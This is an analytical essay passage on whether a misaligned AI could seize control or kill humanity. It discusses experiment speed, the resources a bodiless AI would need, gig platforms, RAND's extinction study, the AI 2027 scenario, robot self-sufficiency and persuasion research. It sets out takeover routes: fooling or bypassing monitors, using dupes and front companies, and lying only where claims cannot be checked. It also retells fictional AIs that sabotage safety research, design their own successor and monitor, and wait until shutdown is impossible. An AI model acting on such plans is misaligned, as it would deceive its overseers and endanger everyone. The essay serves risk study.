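The history of protein folding is better evidence for Yudkowsky's side. A protein is a chain that folds itself into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Yudkowsky's critics thought that even a superintelligence couldn't predict the shape from the chain. In 2008, Yudkowsky himself considered this the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology, and he assumed only that an AI could pick out special proteins that fold predictably. AlphaFold 2, which is not a superintelligence, went further and predicted the shapes of most natural proteins. Anyone who trusted the usual arguments about intractable physics would have badly underestimated what AI could predict.

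But AlphaFold's makers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years, so it didn't work out the shapes from physics alone. It saves biologists a great many experiments because it draws on those earlier ones. Molecular machines made of diamond have no such archive, and Moriarty's ten months would have added only a few blurry pictures to it.

Drexler proposed proteins as the starting point for nanotechnology in 1981, and he wrote in a 2024 essay that AI has removed the obstacle that blocked this approach for forty years. He still thinks the chain of developments "remains long", with several generations of materials and devices after the first protein machines. He expects progress to be limited by design, which AI can speed up, whereas Moriarty's experience suggests that laboratory work will be the limit. If Drexler is right, the many steps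 might be completed quickly. But he also considers nanotechnology less important than it may seem, because AI-driven robotics, factories and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

### Getting more from each test

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares research by very fast thinkers to a three-hour grocery trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse shortens the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

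The same sum applies to research. Suppose that a project takes people *D* years of thinking and *E* years of waiting for tests, one after the other. If an AI thinks *s* times faster and needs only 1/*r* as much time for tests, the project takes

*D*/*s* + *E*/*r* years.

Suppose *D* is seven years and *E* is three. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people finishes seven years of thinking in about six hours, but if it needs as many tests as they do, the project still takes three years. If it can cut the testing time to a tenth, the project takes under four months. At that speed, thinking even faster would save almost no time, and the dispute is about the size of *r*.

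Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways to make *r* large. An AI could notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. It could combine several tests into one and reason out what each one showed. When it can't decide between its ten best guesses, it might build something that works whichever of them is right. Good scientists already do all of these things, and an AI could presumably do them better.

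Their examples don't suggest how much better. They point out that the Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, an improvement of 13 percent. Researchers did map most of the genome in the last two years, so someone who had started with their final methods might have finished very quickly. But the researchers had spent the previous decade developing those methods, partly in the laboratory.

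Einstein is a better example. Yudkowsky and Soares say that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, and that the wait didn't hold up science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, but got only half the right amount. He corrected the error in 1915 by completing the theory, four years before astronomers measured the bending. Otherwise, it would have taken an experiment to find the error. But he could also check his equations against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had been tracking carefully for generations, and the designer of a new molecular machine may have no existing data like that to check a design against.

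There is very little work on how large *r* might be for any particular invention. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how good AI systems might become, but hardly at all about how difficult nanotechnology would be for a given number of them. It proposes choosing a technology, stating what the AI workers can do, and estimating how long they would need. Designs on paper have sometimes been very good guides. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about nineteen years before they worked as he had imagined. Epoch concedes that it chose successful cases. Much work can also remain after the theory is right, as the first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation.

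### Recent results from laboratories

Freitas and Merkle's idea of placing carbon pairs has now worked, though on silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, including Freitas and Merkle, report the result in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). Their tools are molecules that stand upright on a surface, each holding a carbon pair on a germanium atom. At four degrees above absolute zero, the researchers lower a flat silicon chip towards one of these molecules in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. They take an image after each step and stop when the pair has moved to the chip.

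| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four steps succeed about 70 percent of the time, and the result contains eight carbon atoms. A machine that placed the 3,500 atoms of Drexler's gears two at a time would need 1,750 steps. For an even chance of making no mistakes, it would have to succeed at each step 99.96 percent of the time. A lower success rate would be enough if the machine could repair its errors, but finding them would require more images.

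These results confirm part of the theory, since a germanium tool can leave a carbon pair where its designers want it, but the confirmation took many years. Damian Allis, one of the company's scientists, joined its predecessor in 2008, and Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* dates the move from theory to experimental demonstration to 2026. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reports that the company had used a similar tool shortly before that to remove a single chosen hydrogen atom. Cowie and colleagues found that preparing the surface mattered as much as choosing the tool. On silicon without this preparation, the carbon pairs ended up in many different arrangements.

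Protein design has moved much faster. Joseph Watson and colleagues reported in 2023 that 19 percent of the proteins they designed with an AI program called RFdiffusion stuck to their intended targets, roughly a hundred times the rate of an older method. In 2025, Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported rates from 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target, for a program called BindCraft. The same year, Samuel King and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 worked. These viruses were variations on a natural one whose genome is hundreds of times shorter than a typical bacterium's.

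With a 19 percent success rate, a laboratory that tests fifteen independent designs has about a 96 percent chance of finding one that works. So an AI with a laboratory can test designs in batches and doesn't have to be right the first time. In the beaker story, the AI has no such rounds of testing. If ten new proteins all had to work together at the first attempt, the chance of success would be about one in 16 million if each had a 19 percent chance of working, and 35 percent if each had a 90 percent chance. Sticking to a target is also much simpler than working as part of a machine. Nielsen, who considers proteins the best existing example of AI design in biology, finds experts sharply divided on how far the approach will go. Some think the field is full of hype, and others are ready to attempt an artificial cell.

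Robots can make each round of testing quicker. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California that tried to make 58 new materials in 17 days. They reported success with 41. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. In many cases the software had misidentified what the robots had made. If samples aren't identified reliably, making them faster doesn't help, because the designer draws the wrong conclusions from them.

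OpenAI announced a more successful project in February 2026, in which its GPT-5 model planned experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, far more than a human team could test by hand in the same time. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent. GPT-5 found it by trying thousands of mixtures a round rather than working out the best one in advance, though a smarter AI might need to try fewer.

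### Why mathematics is different

AI systems have had much greater success in mathematics. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which the best mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. These results give us a reason to doubt that an AI would fail to solve a problem in nanotechnology just because the best humans have failed.

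A proof contains everything needed to check it. When an AI writes a formal proof, a program such as Lean can go through it line by line, and if it finds an error, the AI can try again at once. The AI can also practise on millions of problems whose answers a computer can mark. A molecular design, by contrast, can be free of mistakes in its reasoning and still fail because one of its assumptions about the world is false. Somebody has to make the molecule and measure it to find that out, so the AI can practise only as fast as a laboratory can work.

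Some of the mathematical progress may carry over to design. Molecular simulations spend much of their computing time on matrix calculations, so better ways to multiply matrices could eventually speed up the simulations, although such methods are often faster only for matrices too large to be practical. Better simulations might determine which bond breaks when a germanium tool lifts away from clean diamond. But they can't account for a contaminated surface or a blunt tip unless somebody measures it first.

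## Whether an engineering route needs people at the start

An AI that has designed a molecular machine still has to find somebody to make it, unless its developers have given it a robotic laboratory. It also needs electricity, spare parts and somewhere to keep its equipment. Until AI systems are self-sufficient, people control all of these things and could in principle refuse to supply them. How much this protects people depends on what the AI has to ask for. Buying steel takes no special social skill, but persuading a general to commit treason might take more than any human has.

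### What an AI without a body has to obtain

The table lists what an AI would need before it could manage alone, and the easiest kind of cooperation that would be enough.

| Need | Cooperation that is enough | When it takes more |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | None, if the AI misuses the servers it already runs on; otherwise an ordinary purchase | The AI needs many thousands of chips and has to hide them |
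| Money | Ordinary trade, or donations | Banks check who controls the account |
| Materials | An ordinary purchase | The law restricts the goods, so the AI needs a dupe or a crooked seller |
| Laboratory work | Unwitting help from a contract laboratory | A scientist would recognise the work as dangerous |
| Construction | Unwitting help from builders working for a front company | The site is too large or strange to explain |
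| Electricity | An ordinary contract | The AI needs its own power stations |
| New chips | An ordinary purchase | The AI wants to make its own, so skilled workers have to teach it their jobs |
| Freedom from interference | Ignorance | Someone is looking for the AI, so it needs an insider's help |

None of the entries in the middle column involves a knowing betrayal. A traitor matters mainly when the AI has to get past someone whose job is to stop it, such as an engineer who monitors its activity or an officer who guards a weapon. Even then, the AI might fool that person or hack the system instead.

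An AI needs electricity more urgently than it needs new chips. A power cut stops it at once, but chips can work for years, so an AI that lost its chip supplier could keep running long after it stopped growing.

Chips are still the hardest item to replace. In January 2026 Cotra listed what AI systems would have to do to keep multiplying without people: maintain the power supply, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how hard this would be in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of what the workers know about particular machines has never been written down. Cotra expects AI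 companies to train their systems on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable. If she is right, the workers will share what they know as part of their jobs, and no AI will have to deceive them to get it.

### AI agents that hire people

People already do odd jobs for AI agents. In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where an agent can post a physical task, choose a worker and pay, all through software. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that 539,000 people registered within two weeks. By December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

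The jobs have mostly been trivial. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions a job counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. It also mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to bring more beer when it was running low. The site had about 11,000 job advertisements at the time, about one for every fifty registered workers. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Many of the profiles may be idle or fake, but the site still seems to have more people willing to work for a machine than jobs for them.

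*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* argues that RentAHuman removes an obstacle for attackers. Attackers who wanted an accomplice in the physical world used to have to search dark-web forums or rely on personal contacts, which was slow and risky. The paper compares the site to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Those services made human eyesight available to any program that could pay, and RentAHuman does the same for physical work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the site has already attracted abuse, but cautions that early data from one platform can't show how common the abuse is.

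Building a factory is much harder to arrange than a beer delivery, because it takes contracts, insurance and a company that can be sued. But agents are taking on somewhat larger jobs. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator describes a trial in which an AI manages a laundromat. For anything bigger, an AI could use a front company, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

### The RAND study

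In May 2025 the RAND Corporation published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

The team looked at three scenarios. In the first, an AI launches all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The team concluded that this would be a catastrophe but some people would survive, because humanity is widely spread. In the second, the AI releases engineered diseases. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach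 communities that had cut themselves off. In the third, the AI has factories make a few hundred million tons of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, which could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team found that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after society had collapsed.

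RAND therefore treats social ability as a requirement, but doesn't specify how much of it an AI would need. In the greenhouse-gas scenario, the factory workers could believe they were making an ordinary industrial product, but hiding the gas itself would be much harder. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that somebody was making CFC-11, a banned gas, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The extra emissions were about 13,000 tons a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount in RAND's scenario. An AI hiding production on the scale of that scenario would have to deceive scientists all over the world or control their instruments.

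Critics of the study reply that conquerors seldom take a country by killing everyone in it. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in 8,000, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then order people to do whatever it still needed, and take as long as it liked to finish the job.

The example leaves out that the German army was already in the country and had threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and that Dutch officials stayed in their jobs and ran much of the occupation. An AI would likewise need a visible and credible force, and officials who would pass on its orders. The Dutch also got their country back five years later, so this was not a permanent takeover.

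The critics are right, though, that an AI must be self-sufficient to kill everyone and survive, but not to take control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world securely while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

### Strong enough to rule, too weak to manage alone

An AI in that position would be in the "Goldilocks zone" that Bales describes. Power over people matters only in this middle range, because a stronger AI would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance.

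Bales isn't sure that there is a middle range in which AI could control humanity but would still need people. If AI improves gradually, it should pass through such a range, but any AI capable of controlling humanity might already be capable enough to do without people. Bales also suggests that an AI could be strong enough in some ways to seize power but weak in others that make human labour useful to it.

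This last possibility seems the most likely for an AI in a data centre. Within a month, a better training run could greatly improve its ability to plan and persuade, but the AI would still need human hands until people had built enough robots. The middle range might therefore last for years, however quickly the software improved.

Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving detailed instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do all the same work at a reasonable cost. He doubts people would put up with it. If they refused, the AI would have to force them, pay them well or give them a reason to want the arrangement.

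People wouldn't necessarily be safe once an AI had passed the middle range. Bales points out that an AI that gets nothing from people has one less reason to avoid harming them. But if its goals were narrow, it might stop paying attention to people, and humanity's loss of power would be temporary.

### How *AI 2027* gets people to build the robots

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI that gets through the middle range with people's consent. In autumn 2027, researchers at an invented American company called OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4, their best AI, is sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings, which divide at this vote.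 In one of them, humans stay in control. The other goes like this:

1. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own aims.
2. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals.
3. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing.
4. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI plan production.
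5. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.
6. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.
7. The two countries agree to replace their AIs with a single shared one, which serves the AIs' goals instead of theirs.
8. In 2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

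Agent-5 gets everything in the table of needs from people who know that it is an AI and are glad to work with it. The investors are sellers, the workers are unwitting helpers and the generals are dupes. Nobody joins a conspiracy, so Agent-5 has no recruits who might report it. It could already try a coup in late 2027, but it waits because people might still be able to switch it off. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also assumes that a misaligned AI would move against people only after it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

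The decisive step in *AI 2027* is social, even though the scenario ends with weapons and robots. *AI 2027* puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the special economic zones for robot factories exist. By then Agent-5 has won the trust of the people who could have stopped it. The weapons and robots come later and make its control permanent.

AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 magical powers of persuasion. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, although it portrays Agent-5 as far better. This claim is fairly convincing for the committee, which already wanted to believe that the AI was safe, but less convincing for the rest of the story. Lobbyists usually have to compete with other lobbyists, and politicians know who pays them. Agent-5 has no serious competitor. It helped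 design the system that monitors it, and the older AIs in that system are either too weak to catch it or on its side. An ordinary lobbyist with the same advantages would also gain a lot of influence, but getting those advantages takes superhuman technical skill.

The story also depends on some luck. If one member of the committee had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie. If China's AI had been honest, it could have told its government that the American weapons programme was based on a lie.

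### How fast an AI-run industry could grow

World output now doubles about every twenty years. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that it doesn't grow faster mainly because factories can't manufacture workers. A country that built twice as many factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. If AI and robots did the work, the country could use the output of its factories to build more factories, more robots and more chips.

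Binder estimates the speed from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces human workers with robots and chips, keeps the production methods of 2017 and calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a rougher estimate based on how quickly manufacturers can build factories and robots today. Epoch AI cites Binder's separate analysis of a stripped-down solar power system that robots could build.

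| Estimate | Time to double |
|---|---|
| AI 2027, special economic zones | About a year, or less with trade |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | From a few years down to months |
| Binder, reinvesting everything | About a year |
| Binder, reinvesting half | 20 months |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Closer to two years |
| Binder's minimal solar system, cited by Epoch AI | Weeks |

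These estimates are not independent, since *AI 2027* says it largely agrees with Forethought's analysis. They also describe an economy that has already replaced its workers, and getting there takes longer. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. Meanwhile, companies compete for machine tools and builders, so factories might employ more people while the boom lasts.

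The starting size matters as much as the doubling time. If the AI-run part of the economy begins at a thousandth of total output and doubles every year, it needs ten years to grow as large as the whole economy is today, or less than seven if it begins at a hundredth. It could grow faster by buying machines from other people, but then it would depend on those people for longer. Nobody could hide an industry of that size, so the AI would need people to keep approving of it, or at least tolerating it, for several years.

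Binder doesn't think a few tasks that robots can't do would prevent the boom. If robots could do nineteen out of twenty tasks, the workers they replaced could move to the twentieth, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer to an economist who doubts the growth rate, but for an AI planning a takeover, the twentieth task is a serious weakness because the people who do it can still stop everything.

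### Robots, repairs and the last human jobs

Cotra thinks AI systems might reach self-sufficiency within five years and probably will within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

They disagree mainly about robots. Factories already make humanoid robots, and Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, but these robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI controlling them, in which case better AI would quickly make the existing bodies useful. Binder agrees. A clever enough controller can do a lot with a crude hand. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have no sense of touch.

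Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and human bodies last for decades and heal when injured. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no substitute, however clever it is. Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

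Binder's calculation shows why companies will keep trying. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But if it broke down every week and each repair cost $10,000, it would lose money, because it would earn only about $5,000 between repairs.

The number of robots also has to grow enormously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts production of humanoid robots at perhaps 10,000 a year as of 2025. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million a month, which is 1,200 times that rate and means about ten doublings in less than four years. Converting car factories could make this possible, but the owners or the government would have to agree.

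Repair work may be among the last jobs to be automated, because every fault is different and many are in awkward places. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reported that a company was recording its repair workers with cameras and other sensors to train robots. Customers let the company film in their homes in exchange for free repairs. The project suggests that robots still lack many of the skills plumbers have.

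Cotra asked Lee how many people an almost automated civilisation would still need. She thought a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take millions, and perhaps hundreds of millions, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. If the AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck. An AI might be able to guard, bribe or terrify a few thousand people in one place, but it could hardly do that to millions of people on every continent without something like a government.

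An AI might avoid all this by inventing small machines that copy themselves from common materials. Cotra treats this as a second path to self-sufficiency, which could arrive before the robots. How soon it arrives depends on how many experiments the design takes, and someone would have to run those experiments too.

### Living off what people leave behind

Some writers on AI risk think an AI could manage with much less than a modern economy. They imagine that everyone on Earth has died, leaving one very intelligent AI on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each chip and panel together run another copy of the AI. Solar panels last about thirty years and chips may last for decades, so the copies would have plenty of time to rebuild a simple chip industry. They might draw circuits with electron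 beams, which is very slow but needs much simpler machines than chipmakers use today.

The opposing view is that robots and chips stop being useful soon after their supply chains fail, and that without people the electricity grid would go down within days. An AI that attacked too early would therefore destroy the industry it depended on. It would have to automate the economy first, which would give people time to notice. After realising that the imagined AI wasn't connected to the grid, one defender of this view conceded that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

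The story depends on how much hardware a copy needs. A modern AI chip in a data centre uses about a kilowatt, counting the cooling. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over a year, so each chip would need about thirteen panels, plus batteries for the night. If one copy needed two dozen chips, as large models did a few years ago, it would need more than 300 panels. That would take a small solar farm instead of a roof, though many such farms exist.

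So an AI might survive with far less industry than Lee's millions of workers suggest, provided that nobody was trying to stop it. This makes the story more relevant to extinction than to takeover, because two robots with a cart of stolen solar panels would not control the world's future while billions of hostile people were still alive.

### Needing help is not the same as needing charm

Large organisations have often got people to build things whose purpose they didn't understand. At its peak the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people, and most of them didn't know what they were working on. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wasn't known for his charm, but he had money and authority, and he divided the work so that each person saw only a small part. Even so, Soviet spies learned a great deal about the bomb.

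An AI could divide up work in the same way, and it could pay people. It would lack Groves's authority, his guards, and the patriotism of a country at war. It could get some of that authority from a company or a government, as Agent-5 does, or it could stick to projects small enough not to need it. Neither approach requires more social skill than some humans already have.

Superhuman social skill would matter more if the AI were in a hurry, had to keep a large project secret, or faced people who were already suspicious. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of meeting each of the eight needs in the table and these chances are independent. It then has a 66 percent chance of meeting them all. If people guard one of them so well that the chance of meeting it falls to 10 percent, the overall chance drops to 7 percent. The AI might find a way around the obstacle, for instance by stealing chips it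 can't buy. Otherwise it has to persuade someone who has been warned about it and whose job is to refuse.

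## How well AI systems persuade and pressure people so far

An AI needs more than ordinary persuasive skill to win over someone whose job is to refuse it. Researchers have mostly measured AI persuasion in a much easier setting, where they pay people to discuss an issue with a chatbot for about ten minutes and ask their opinion on it before and after.

### Opinions after one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

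The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Chatbots shifted American voters less than Canadian or Polish voters. Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, tested chatbots that supported a presidential candidate on more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Donald Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points. For comparison,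 *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

An average shift of a few points can mean that everyone moves slightly or that a few people move a long way. The effect on an election depends on how many people switch sides. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved 4 points in the same direction, 4 percent of people would cross the midpoint. If most people were close to 0 or 100, far fewer would.

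The share of people who said they had switched their vote was close to the even-spread figure. The Star's *Studies* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior member of Lin's team, as saying that about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles switched. *Regulating AI Persuasion*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, gives one in 11 for a chatbot backing Mark Carney and one in 13 for one backing his rival Pierre Poilievre. These figures come from survey answers, and people don't always vote as they say they will.

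Most of the effect also fades. After a month, about a third remained in the American study and 36 to 42 percent in the British one. If an AI talked once to each of the 5 million opposing voters in an evenly split electorate of 10 million, and one in 25 switched, 200,000 people would change sides. If switches fade as opinions do, about 67,000 would remain a month later, changing the margin by 1.3 percentage points. That would decide a close election but not a lopsided one, and a rival with its own AI could cancel some of it.

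### AI against human persuaders

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context. Two experiments from 2025 show how much the details can matter.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. GPT-4 with these facts had 81 percent higher odds than a human of gaining agreement. This means that when the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the facts, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

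That result is now weaker evidence that GPT-4 is especially good at tailoring its arguments to individuals. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error and said the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal facts was not statistically significant. In the much larger British study, personal information added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. These studies don't rule out a larger benefit for an AI that has read years of someone's email, because they gave the AI very little personal information.

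In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was promoting, which might be right or wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 percent of the time and human persuaders 59.9 percent. When the promoted answer was wrong, they followed Claude 45.7 percent of the time and humans 35.4 percent. Another model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than people overall, though it was better at misleading quiz takers.

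Most of these human persuaders were ordinary members of the public. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited stronger ones, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

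| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The speed and length of the AI's replies, shown in the last row, explain most of its lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims also fell from 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded people more.

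If "superhuman" means better than the best experts and not just faster, the AI is combining expert skill with enormous speed. But outside an experiment, nobody would slow it down. It also costs far less. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, while the few thousand words an AI writes in that time cost pennies.

The experiment also has the longest follow-up. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. If changes in opinion kept fading as quickly as they do in the first month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so a small part of the change seems to last. Nobody has tested whether further conversations would add to it.

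### Whether better models persuade better

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. In the 2025 British study, persuasion rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so size alone would add about 1.1 points a year. But the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had trained extensively for public use.

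Later training can matter more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a model small enough to run on a laptop, using a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A developer or government that limited only the largest models would therefore leave a lot of persuasive ability available.

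The contest with the debaters allows a rough comparison over time. Models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 moved people about 13 points, compared with 11.8 points for the better version of GPT-4o in early 2025. The issues differed, and the newer models always used the most effective known strategy, so the underlying improvement may be even smaller than this roughly one-point difference. AI improved far more at mathematics over the same period. There may be a limit to how far anyone can move a stranger's opinion in fifteen minutes, in which case these tests would not detect further gains in skill well.

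### Persuasion and truth

Changes that make a chatbot more persuasive tend to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to fill its arguments with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average. Rand suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model asked for more and more evidence eventually runs out of real evidence and starts making it up.

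False claims don't seem to make AI systems more persuasive. When the British team told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. So a misaligned AI might gain little from lying in this kind of argument, but it would also run little risk of being caught. People in the 2026 contest were hardly more likely to say their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

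People notice lies about things they already know. In the quiz, people who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6 percent. There was no such drop for human persuaders. An AI that needed people's trust for years would therefore have reason to be honest about whatever they could check, and to lie only on the few occasions when lying mattered.

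### From an opinion to a costly act

A takeover may depend on getting a person to act, and changing what people think doesn't reliably change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can get people to act in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using eight real petitions and 14,779 British adults. To count as signing, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

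The chatbot version that packed the conversation with facts changed opinions the most but raised petition signing the least, though still by 16 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. AI thus seems better at getting sympathisers to act than at turning opponents into activists. This fits the plan in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, where the AI looks for people who already want power.

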